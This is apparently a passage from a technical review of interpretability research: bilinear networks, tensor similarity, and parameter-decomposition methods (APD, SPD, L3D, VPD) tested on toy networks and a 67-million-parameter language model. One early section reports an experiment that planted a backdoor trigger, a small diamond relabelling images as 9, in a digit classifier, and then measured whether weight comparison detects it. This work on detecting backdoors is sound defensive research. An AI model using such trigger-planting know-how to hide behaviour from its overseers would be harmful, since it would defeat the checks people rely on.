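The first replaces attention as well. Ordinary attention already contains a product of two inputs, since the score between tokens $x$ and $y$ is $x^T W_Q^T W_K\, y$. The antisymmetric part of $W_Q^T W_K$ matters here because $x$ and $y$ are usually different. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, studies the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in trained language models and observes that they tend to resemble those of rank-one matrices. Ordinary attention then applies a softmax to the scores, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one but is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention instead multiplies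 two patterns of scores entry by entry. A transformer made only of bilinear parts is a polynomial in its inputs.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this to compare whole networks through their weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, equals the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs over all inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but they calculate it without running either network. It equals 1 only if one network computes a positive multiple of the other's function. A deep network's full tensor would be far too large to store, so they work through the layers one by one.

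In their most interesting test, they planted a backdoor in a one-layer classifier of house numbers. They added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The classifier learned to call 96% of marked images a 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers then measured how much less similar checkpoints from before and after the change were to each other than checkpoints from the same phase:

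| Comparison | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison is the clearest, but it requires knowing about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity points to the right digit without that knowledge, but it needs a clean version of the network for comparison and does not identify the trigger. Because it assumes normally distributed inputs, it can also register changes that would not show up on any real image. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown more thoroughly that the measure detects changes than that it attributes them to particular components. Their largest test, on general text, used a transformer with two attention layers, and the measure distinguished phases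 of training that other measures did not separate.

The other direction applies quadratic functions to ordinary language models. A bilinear autoencoder is a sparse dictionary in which each feature's activation is a quadratic function of the model's activations, $x^T Q_i x$, so one feature can cover a curve or a cluster instead of a single direction. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) introduced the method in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and found, for example, a feature in which the first digits of years form a circle. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied it to the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Features that combined a few directions reconstructed the model's activations better than features with one direction each. One of the features separates uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place.

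The eigenvectors here come from the autoencoder's weights, and the language model's own weights remain as hard to read as before. Dooms and colleagues also leave ablation of these features to future work. They compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties and found that the spaces covered by two dictionaries with similar penalties agreed by more than 90%, but their individual features agreed by only 15 to 50%, so the choice of units is still open. They suggest that finding the true set of features may matter less than finding the easiest one to interpret, provided the sets reconstruct the activations about equally well.

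## Splitting parameters into components: tests on toy networks

To label what a bilinear layer in a language model does, a reader still needs directions that someone learned from activations. Parameter decomposition looks for its units in the weights themselves. It treats all the weights of a trained network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and writes that vector as a sum of parameter components of the same length:

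$$\theta^* = \sum_{c} P_c$$

The components should also be specialized, so that the network needs only a few of them to produce its output on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the sky is blue as an example. A network might store this fact across neurons in several layers, but a single vector in parameter space could hold all the relevant contributions. Setting that vector to zero should then not change the output on inputs that do not involve the fact.

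### Five pieces from a matrix of rank two

The pentagon network shows how a matrix can have more components than dimensions. SVD splits its 2-by-5 matrix $W$ into only two pieces, but $W$ is also the sum of five rank-one matrices that each keep one column:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.309 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.951 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \dots = \sum_{c=1}^{5} W_c\, e_c^T$$

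Here $W_c$ is column $c$ of $W$, and $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 2 is active, the second piece produces the hidden vector $(0.309, 0.951)$ and the other four produce zero, so deleting those four makes no difference. SVD gives two pieces instead of five, but most features need both.

The same pieces also have to work when $W^T$ reads the features back from two dimensions. The unused pieces no longer produce zero in this step, because the feature directions overlap. But when a single feature is active, the bias and the ReLU remove everything these pieces add, so deleting them doesn't change the output, as it would without the ReLU.

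When features 2 and 5 are both active, the network wrongly outputs feature 1. A faithful decomposition has to reproduce this mistake, so it needs piece 1 as well as pieces 2 and 5, even though feature 1 is absent. If the features are rarely active, such mistakes are uncommon and the average number of pieces in use stays low.

### Choosing components with gradients

Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition whose components sum exactly to the original network's weights, $\theta^*$, without explaining how the network works. All but the last component are unrelated networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks, and the last is whatever remains after subtracting the others from $\theta^*$. On each task, a single component gives the right output, but none of the components need resemble anything in the original network.

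Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), therefore trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss compares the original output with the output of a network built from only the most important components for that input. In some experiments, APD also compares hidden activations, because a different computation could give the same output.
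- The simplicity loss adds up $\lambda^p$ over the singular values $\lambda$ of every matrix in the components in use, with $p$ between 0 and 1. This favours low rank. With $p = 0.5$, two singular values of 1 cost 2, whereas one of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a matrix of the same overall size, costs about 1.19.

The last two losses approximate the length of a description of what the network does on each input. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits. If two rank-one pieces always act together, naming them separately takes 20 bits, and merging them into one component reduces that to 10. If they often act apart, merging them wastes bits on a piece that is not in use. The best grouping therefore depends on how often pieces act together and on how precisely the description records their strengths.

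Finding the important components by experiment would mean testing every combination, and 100 components have $2^{100}$ combinations. APD instead estimates the effect of removing a component from the gradient:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum estimates the change in output $o$ by treating the output as a linear function of the weights, and the formula combines these estimates over all $d$ outputs. APD then keeps the highest-scoring components, up to a fixed total for each batch of inputs.

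The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. If one component contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes $-4$, the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. Both components therefore get a score of zero, yet removing the second would raise the output to 3.

### Three tests of APD

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks for which they thought they knew the right components. They started with the pentagon network and a larger version that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. In both, APD found components close to the individual columns of $W$. The pentagon network was harder to decompose, and APD succeeded only when they took the gradients from the decomposed model instead of the original. They suspect that the heavy interference in two dimensions caused the difficulty.

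The second network has to compute more functions than it has neurons. For each of 100 inputs between $-1$ and 1, most of them zero, it should output

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and one MLP layer with 50 neurons reads from and writes to the stream. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions. If each neuron computed only one function, the layer could compute only half of the functions.

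APD started with 130 components, because some always become useless during training, and found one for each of the 100 inputs. Each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for its input. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but changed a lot if they did not. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, so removing them caused errors whenever that input was active.

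The third network performs the same task with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD again found components for single inputs, but more components than before served two inputs. The components had weights in both layers, so a method that handles one layer at a time could not have found them whole.

APD was impractical for much larger networks because each component can be as large as the whole network, and finding the right answer often required extensive tuning. The number of components to keep was especially hard to choose, since nobody would know the right number for a real model.

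### Removing components at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^T,$$

where $C$ can exceed the rank of the matrix. This is much cheaper. In the network with 50 neurons, a full APD component has 100,000 entries, so 130 of them need 13 million. SPD used 100 subcomponents for each of the two matrices, which takes 210,000 numbers plus some small helper networks.

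SPD also replaces the gradient estimate with a learned one. Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of it the network needs to keep its output the same on input $x$. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 can be ablated completely. A small helper network predicts the importance from $V_c \cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation vector entering the matrix.

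During training, SPD draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

It then runs the network with these altered weights and penalizes any difference from the original output. A separate penalty pushes the importances towards zero, and a third loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original matrix.

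Suppose only feature 1 is active in the pentagon network and the helper network gives piece 1 an importance of 0.4. Piece 1's multiplier then falls between 0.4 and 1, so the output is usually too weak, and the resulting error pushes the importance up. The other four pieces can have an importance of 0, because their multipliers can then take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the output.

Removing pieces by random amounts also rules out the decomposition made of unrelated networks. If SPD always removed unimportant pieces completely, it could put the leftover weights in a piece that is never used. Under random ablation, parts of that piece and of the other unrelated networks are nearly always present, and they spoil the output. SPD therefore tests, on the combinations it draws, the requirement that one can remove unneeded pieces in any combination and to any degree.

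### How closely the pieces match

For networks that store features, both papers report the cosine similarity between each column of $W$ and the same column in its best-matching component, and the ratio of their lengths. A perfect score is 1 on both:

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
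| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's components are about 7 to 11% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity loss, which falls when singular values shrink. With $p = 0.5$, halving a singular value of 1 reduces its contribution to the loss from 1 to 0.71. SPD doesn't need this loss because its pieces already have rank one. It penalizes each piece's importance rather than the size of its weights.

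The scores are weaker evidence for APD than they look. If one component contained the whole of $W$ and the others were empty, every column would have a perfect match and both scores would be 1. The evidence that APD separated the features comes from plots of the components, which show one large column in each. SPD could not get a perfect score on the pentagon this way, because its components are rank-one matrices. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line, and the five feature directions do not.

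These networks are also easy in one respect, because each input coordinate is a feature and the right answer is therefore the columns of the stored matrix. The network with 50 neurons is a better test of finding hidden units, since its random embedding spreads each input over 1,000 coordinates. In that network, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input, and they matched the original neurons' contributions more closely than APD's components had.

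APD had divided the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per input, but SPD found 50 subcomponents, nearly all of which were active whichever input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single component of rank 50 that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. They had been unsure which result was right, but now think that APD's was wrong because it kept an unsuitable number of components. SPD's result reconstructs the computation more cleanly, but it also depends on a setting, the penalty on importance. With a heavier penalty, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece per input too, and the errors in the output were larger. With a lighter penalty, it used several pieces of the input matrix for each input.

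Bushnaq and colleagues consider this penalty much more forgiving than APD's fixed number of components. SPD also succeeded on a three-layer network with 51 neurons, where APD had struggled. However, the results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents contributed slightly more than the original neurons. The researchers do not know why. They still had to group the subcomponents into full components by hand, which was possible only because they knew roughly what to expect.

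### Features that share a weight

Olah and colleagues object that mechanisms may not add up linearly in the first place. In their example, a network stores two features as opposites and doubles both with one shared weight. Let the two features share one dimension:

$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h)$$

When only one feature is active, the network outputs twice that feature's value. Doubling either $x_1$ or $x_2$ takes a weight of 2. If these were separate mechanisms whose weights add, the weight would have to be 4, but it is 2. Splitting the weight equally between the features also fails, because removing $x_2$'s half would leave a weight of 1, which is too small to double $x_1$.

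In a similar test of SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two halves of the pentagon network. All five features pass through this matrix. SPD found five subcomponents for $W$, as before, but only two for the identity matrix, and both were needed on almost every input. Their directions are arbitrary, because any perpendicular pair adds up to the identity, so only their sum is meaningful. In the version with 40 features, SPD found ten subcomponents for the identity matrix. APD failed on this test.

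One possible answer to Olah and colleagues is that the shared weight is a single mechanism that doubles whatever lies along its axis. Braun and colleagues had already argued for treating a linear map as one component, however many features pass through it. They regard this as an advantage over transcoders, which can keep dividing the same map among ever narrower features. The answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up on finding a separate component for each thing the network does to each feature. Changing the shared component so that the network stops doubling $x_1$ would also stop it from doubling $x_2$.

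If such sharing is common in language models, their components could be large and active on most inputs, which would make them of little use for interpreting the model. Braun and colleagues say they assume that mechanisms add together, and that only experiments can settle whether this is true of real networks. The assumption holds approximately in the networks they tested and in current theoretical constructions for computing in superposition. These are reasons to try the method, but they don't show how much sharing a trained language model contains.

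### Whether the test network computes in superposition

The network with 50 neurons seemed to show that parameter decomposition can separate computations in superposition. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network's low loss comes from something other than computation in superposition. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, also worked on APD.

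The explanation lies in the random embedding. If $E$ is the embedding matrix, the residual stream carries the inputs straight to the output as $E^T E\,x$. This would equal $x$ if the 100 embedding directions were exactly perpendicular, but random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in size. With $M = I - E^T E$, the direct path supplies $x - Mx$. Since the target is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the MLP has to supply

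$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

The second term mixes each input into the outputs of the others. Nobody intended it to be part of the task.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target, so that they could change $M$. The baseline to beat is a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others. An ignored function costs

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6},$$

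which makes the average over all 100 functions about 0.083. With the original mixing term, the trained network beat this baseline on sparse inputs. With $M = 0$, it did not. As they increased the size of a random $M$ from zero, the loss fell until the entries were around 0.03 and then rose again. A network trained with mixing also went back to the baseline loss when they continued its training without mixing, so the mixing had not simply helped it find a better way to compute the ReLUs.

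The neurons mostly read from and write to the 50-dimensional space where $M$ has positive eigenvalues, which also suggests that $M$ shapes the solution. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from $M$ alone that also beat the baseline, but these weights had a higher loss than the trained network. They have not fully worked out what the trained network does, and their baseline figure strictly applies only to the task without mixing. These gaps do not affect the result with $M = 0$, which is hard to reconcile with a network that computes 100 ReLUs in superposition.

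Braun and colleagues named the task "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to an earlier version of the critique for an explanation of how the network may work, and they do not dispute it.

The critique does not show that APD or SPD decomposed the network wrongly. SPD's 100 input subcomponents still match the trained weights, whatever the network gains from those weights. But each subcomponent probably also carries its input's share of the mixing, so "computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$" is at best an incomplete label. The objection presumably applies to the two- and three-layer networks too, since they use the same task and kind of embedding. The toy-network tests therefore provide good evidence that the methods can separate features a network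 stores in superposition, but little evidence that they can separate functions it computes in superposition.

### Directions taken from the loss

Another way to find directions in parameter space is to ask which changes to the weights would alter the output. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, compare the network's output on one input with its output on another, chosen at random. The gradient of the difference shows how a small change to each weight would move the first output towards the second or away from it. Their method, L3D, learns a set of low-rank directions, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct each gradient:

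$$\nabla D \approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla D$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ measures how strongly each learned direction is present in the gradient, $\Lambda$ keeps only the strongest, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns these back into a gradient. Matena and Raffel had earlier used curvature instead of the gradient. They decomposed each input's Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the weights.

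On the pentagon network, L3D found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues also trained a network whose 10 outputs are different mixtures of its 10 inputs, computed through 5 hidden dimensions, so the weights for different inputs must overlap. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients they calculated from these directions agreed well with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$).

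L3D had more trouble with a deeper network that squares each of its five inputs. It still found a direction for each input, but the error was 32%. Much of this error probably came from a setting that allowed only half a direction per input on average. Moving the weights along one of the directions changed the matching output much more than the others, even when the moves were fairly large.

The directions L3D finds don't add up to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary. They describe how the output would respond to a change in the weights, which is useful for editing a model, but they don't divide up what the weights already do. L3D also relies on gradients, so, like APD, it can miss a weight whose effect appears only after a large change.

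Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on a language model, splitting one attention layer of an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories into 100 directions, with an error of 40%. One direction mattered most after the word "Thank" and mainly affected the score for "you". Another mattered most after "Once upon" and mainly affected the score for "a". Both come from a list of ten favourites, and even in that list the most affected tokens include unrelated fragments such as "ptions" and "irled". The researchers judged that most of the 100 directions had a recognizable role from the texts where each direction mattered most, but they did not test their descriptions on new text.

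## Splitting the parameters of a small language model

The toy tests used networks whose correct components the researchers thought they knew. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried parameter decomposition on a language model, whose correct components nobody knows. Several of them had developed APD and SPD, and half work at Goodfire, an interpretability research company.

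Their model is an ordinary transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has 3,072 MLP neurons and six attention heads. They decomposed the six weight matrices in each layer, four for attention and two for the MLP, but left out the embedding and unembedding. Across all four layers, the decomposed matrices hold about 28 million weights.

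The new method, VPD, keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and their causal importances. A single helper network now predicts these importances at each token. A remainder holds whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce, so the subcomponents and remainder always add up to the original matrix. The remainder's importance is 0 by definition. The main changes are a harder ablation test and a penalty on using subcomponents frequently.

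### Looking for the worst ablation

Suppose the model gives some token a score of 5. Component A adds 3 to this score and component B subtracts 3:

| Components kept | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5 |
| Neither | 5 |
| A only | 8 |
| B only | 2 |

If the only test were to remove every unneeded component at once, A and B could both have an importance of 0, because the score would stay at 5. Combining explanations of several inputs could then produce wrong scores. If a second input needs A but not B, the combined explanation keeps A and drops B, so the first input scores 8 instead of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep SPD's stricter requirement, which covers every combination of removals and makes both A and B important on the first input.

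SPD's random ablations would also detect this case, but less clearly. Keeping random amounts of A and B puts the score off by 1 on average, while the worst choice puts it off by 3. The gap grows with the number of components. If 100 unneeded components each add 0.1 to a score and another 100 each subtract 0.1, random ablation typically shifts the score by about 0.4, but keeping only the positive ones shifts it by 10.

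VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in the amount of each ablation would affect the KL divergence from the original predictions, then adjusts all the amounts to increase that divergence. It makes three of these updates per training step and carries the amounts over to the next batch of text, which takes less computation than starting again. The reconstruction loss gives equal weight to these adversarial ablations and to random ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without the search, they could afterwards find ablations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

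The search can also be too strict a test. The 200 small effects in the example might be interference between circuits in superposition, which does little harm in the real network because the effects mostly cancel. A correct decomposition would treat these circuits as unneeded, but the search would still find ablations that make it fail. To reduce this problem, the evaluation applies one set of ablations to a whole batch of texts, so the search cannot tune them to the interference in a single text. How robust a correct decomposition should be is still an open question.

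### A penalty on frequent use

A subcomponent of rank one can still do more than one job. If two unrelated circuits read different directions but write the same one, their sum also has rank one:

$$u\,v_1^T + u\,v_2^T = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^T$$

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. A subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along its reading direction or against it.

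SPD's penalty on importance doesn't discourage such mergers. If each circuit needs its piece at four tokens, and the tokens are different, the merged piece is important at eight tokens. The separate pieces also add up to eight. VPD adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c), \qquad n_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} g_c^{\,p}$$

where $g_c$ is the importance of subcomponent $c$ at a token. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $n_c$ closer to a plain count of the tokens that need the subcomponent. With plain counts, the merged piece costs $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ and the two separate pieces cost $2 \times 4 \log_2 5 \approx 18.6$.

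The same arithmetic could also favor splitting what is really one mechanism. A piece that responds to all animals might become one piece for cats and another for dogs, if each has no effect on the other's inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with more unrelated roles, so the number of units depends partly on the strength of the penalty. They found the formula largely by trial and error, although they also give an argument for it based on description length. They are not confident that it is the best choice.

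### How much of the model survives

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 had an importance above zero at a typical token, or eight or nine per matrix. The loss depends on which subcomponents remain:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
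| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it had the same loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even the increase from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponds to losing about 18% of the training compute.

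The 82% figure shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the right weights. Because it is calculated with all 38,912 of them, it is little evidence of whether 205 are enough. The relevant row for that is importance above 0, where perplexity is about 26% higher than in the original model. An explanation based only on those subcomponents would describe a noticeably worse model.

Bushnaq and colleagues could have made the results in the lower rows nearly perfect by training for them directly, but the resulting subcomponents might have had little to do with the original computation. They cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. VPD does about as well while altering 24 matrices at once, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is loose.

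The adversarial results are less encouraging. With a fresh search on 128 texts, the KL divergence from the original predictions grew as follows:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore much worse than a uniform guess, even though the search could ablate only what VPD had marked as unneeded. The search also had to use the same ablations for all 128 texts, so interference in one unusual text cannot explain the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more. They do not want complete robustness but suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

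### Subcomponents and dimensions

Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, for a combined maximum of $24 \times 768 = 18{,}432$. The 9,972 subcomponents in use are well below that, which might suggest that the weights hold fewer mechanisms than dimensions and have no need for superposition. But a single matrix could still have more than 768, and the layers differ a lot:

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average per token |
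|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

In layer 1, every matrix has fewer subcomponents in use than the limit. The query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layer have 15, 48, 226 and 97 in use, and the two MLP matrices together have 462.

Layer 0 probably has at least one matrix above the limit of 768. The query and key matrices can't exceed it, because VPD gave them only 512 subcomponents each. If the other four matrices also stayed within the limit, they would hold at most 3,072, leaving 637 for the query and key matrices. That looks high, since those two matrices use only 63 in layer 1. In layer 3 they would have to hold 400, which also looks high. The total for layer 2 is too small to show whether any matrix exceeds the limit.

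Even an exact count of subcomponents for every matrix would not show whether the weights are in superposition. Splitting one mechanism too finely could produce more than 768 subcomponents, and even fewer than 768 can overlap. The five directions of the pentagon network, for example, would still share two dimensions inside a larger matrix. Comparing the number of subcomponents with the number of dimensions their directions span would be more informative.

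The count also leaves out whatever VPD lost. Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raises the loss by 0.23, so the ones that VPD discards at each token must contribute to the model's predictions. Weak features that overlap heavily with others are presumably among the hardest to preserve, and these matter most for measuring superposition.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. There is no obvious way to match a transcoder feature with a subcomponent, so they counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and active parameters. VPD increased the loss less by all three measures.

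However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on the activations at each layer. When the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. They still consider the comparison favourable to VPD because it did not overfit to its own objective, whereas the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training. VPD's main advantage is therefore that it divides the original weights, apparently without needing more active units than a transcoder.

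VPD's subcomponents and the transcoders' units were about equally easy to interpret. In an intruder test, a language model sees several texts that activate a unit and has to pick out one that does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The subcomponents were competitive with transcoders trained layer by layer and did better than transcoders trained on the final output. But this result depended on ignoring importances below 0.1, because texts with very low importance made the subcomponents look much less coherent.

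Transcoders and VPD differed more clearly in feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with half, twice and four times as many starting subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents became important at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and loss stayed about the same. When they enlarged the transcoder dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of active features grew almost in proportion.

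The ablation test explains this difference. If VPD replaced one subcomponent with ten narrow copies, each for a different kind of text, and marked only one as important at a time, random and adversarial ablations would leave some of the other nine partly switched on. Their contributions would make the output too large. A transcoder has no such test, so it can add narrow features freely.

This is good evidence that the starting number of subcomponents does not determine how many VPD finds. The frequency penalty could still affect the number, and runs that find the same number of subcomponents may not find the same ones. One earlier worry about splitting now looks less serious. In the toy tests, SPD split an output matrix into too many pieces when the penalty on importance was heavy. Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this to a technical detail that allowed subcomponents to have slightly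 negative multipliers, and the excess splitting largely disappeared after they changed that detail.

### One computation in several attention heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers, so explanations built on them usually treat each attention head as a single unit. VPD decomposes the attention matrices in the same way as the other weight matrices, and a subcomponent can have weights in several heads.

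An attention head decides how much the current token should attend to an earlier one by multiplying a query from the first by a key from the second. If $x$ and $y$ are the two tokens' activation vectors, the score in head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$\text{score}_h(x, y) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,\Big((u_c^h)^T R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\Big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot y)$$

Here $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. Each $v$ is the direction a subcomponent reads, $u^h$ is the part of its output belonging to head $h$, and $R_\tau$ is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens. The middle factor contains only weights, so we can tell before running the model at which distances a pair can raise the score. Layer 1 uses only $15 \times 48 = 720$ pairs.

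Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention there, and other heads in the layer do the same to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent, important at 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent, important at 99.8%. Both have sizeable weights in several heads, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent had little effect. Subtracting this pair's contribution from the attention scores removed recent-token attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

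The ablations make this one of the best-supported results in the paper. It is less clear why the model spreads the computation over several heads. The online version of the paper compares the parts of the residual stream that the heads read and finds weak signs that these parts differ. If they do, several heads could carry more information from the previous token than one head could.

A subcomponent's role can depend on which other subcomponent it interacts with. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text. Each head does this over a different range of distances. The label "previous-token" would therefore describe only part of what the query subcomponent does.

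Another pair shows that a subcomponent can respond without being important. One query subcomponent responds strongly to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, whatever comes before them. But it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", because a matching key subcomponent also responds only in those cases. In "she is", no matching key subcomponent responds, so removing the query subcomponent makes little difference. The match is crude, since the verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

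### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced a few predictions through the whole network. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction, first with adversarial ablations and then with a simpler test that just switches off everything outside the set:

| How they chose the set | Size | "her" with the rest off | "her" under adversarial ablation |
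|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| By switching off the rest | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the attention layer at the top of the network. The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Removing the last of the four from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

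The small set is nevertheless a poor account of what the model does. It gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does because it leaves out pathways that raise the probability of other words. When the adversarial search restores some of those pathways, the prediction collapses. The set of 150 is much more robust to this search, but it is also incomplete and far too large for the researchers to interpret in full. One subcomponent in the neat pathway responds to scientific text as well as to women's names, so a subcomponent can still be polysemantic.

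A second example compares the two tests with an ablation of the original model. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. In the traced circuit, the same removal lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, close to the result in the original model, but left it at about 1.000 when everything outside the circuit was off.

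Many methods for finding circuits use tests like the simpler one, and Bushnaq and colleagues think these methods probably share the problem. Two or three prompts are too few to show how common it is, but they do suggest that some explanations of language models look short because the test was too easy.

Even the larger sets record only how strongly one subcomponent affects another on one prompt. These strengths come from gradients, which can be misleading when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token. The traced connections alone are also not enough to compute the model's output, because that would require an account of how subcomponents combine at the MLP neurons. A preliminary analysis suggests that these combinations are simpler than they might have been.

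### Editing emoticons by hand

If we know a subcomponent's role, we should be able to change that role by changing its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" instead of ")" after the colon. Colons have many other uses, so the researchers could not simply change what the model predicts after every colon.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They picked one, $u\,v^T$, kept its reading direction $v$ and replaced what it writes:

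$$W' = W - u\,v^T - \alpha\,\hat{u}_o\,v^T$$

Here $\hat{u}_o$ is the direction that raises the score for "o", scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is presumably there because $v \cdot x$ is negative at the start of an emoticon. (The paper also describes the edit as adding the new direction to $u$ instead of replacing it.)

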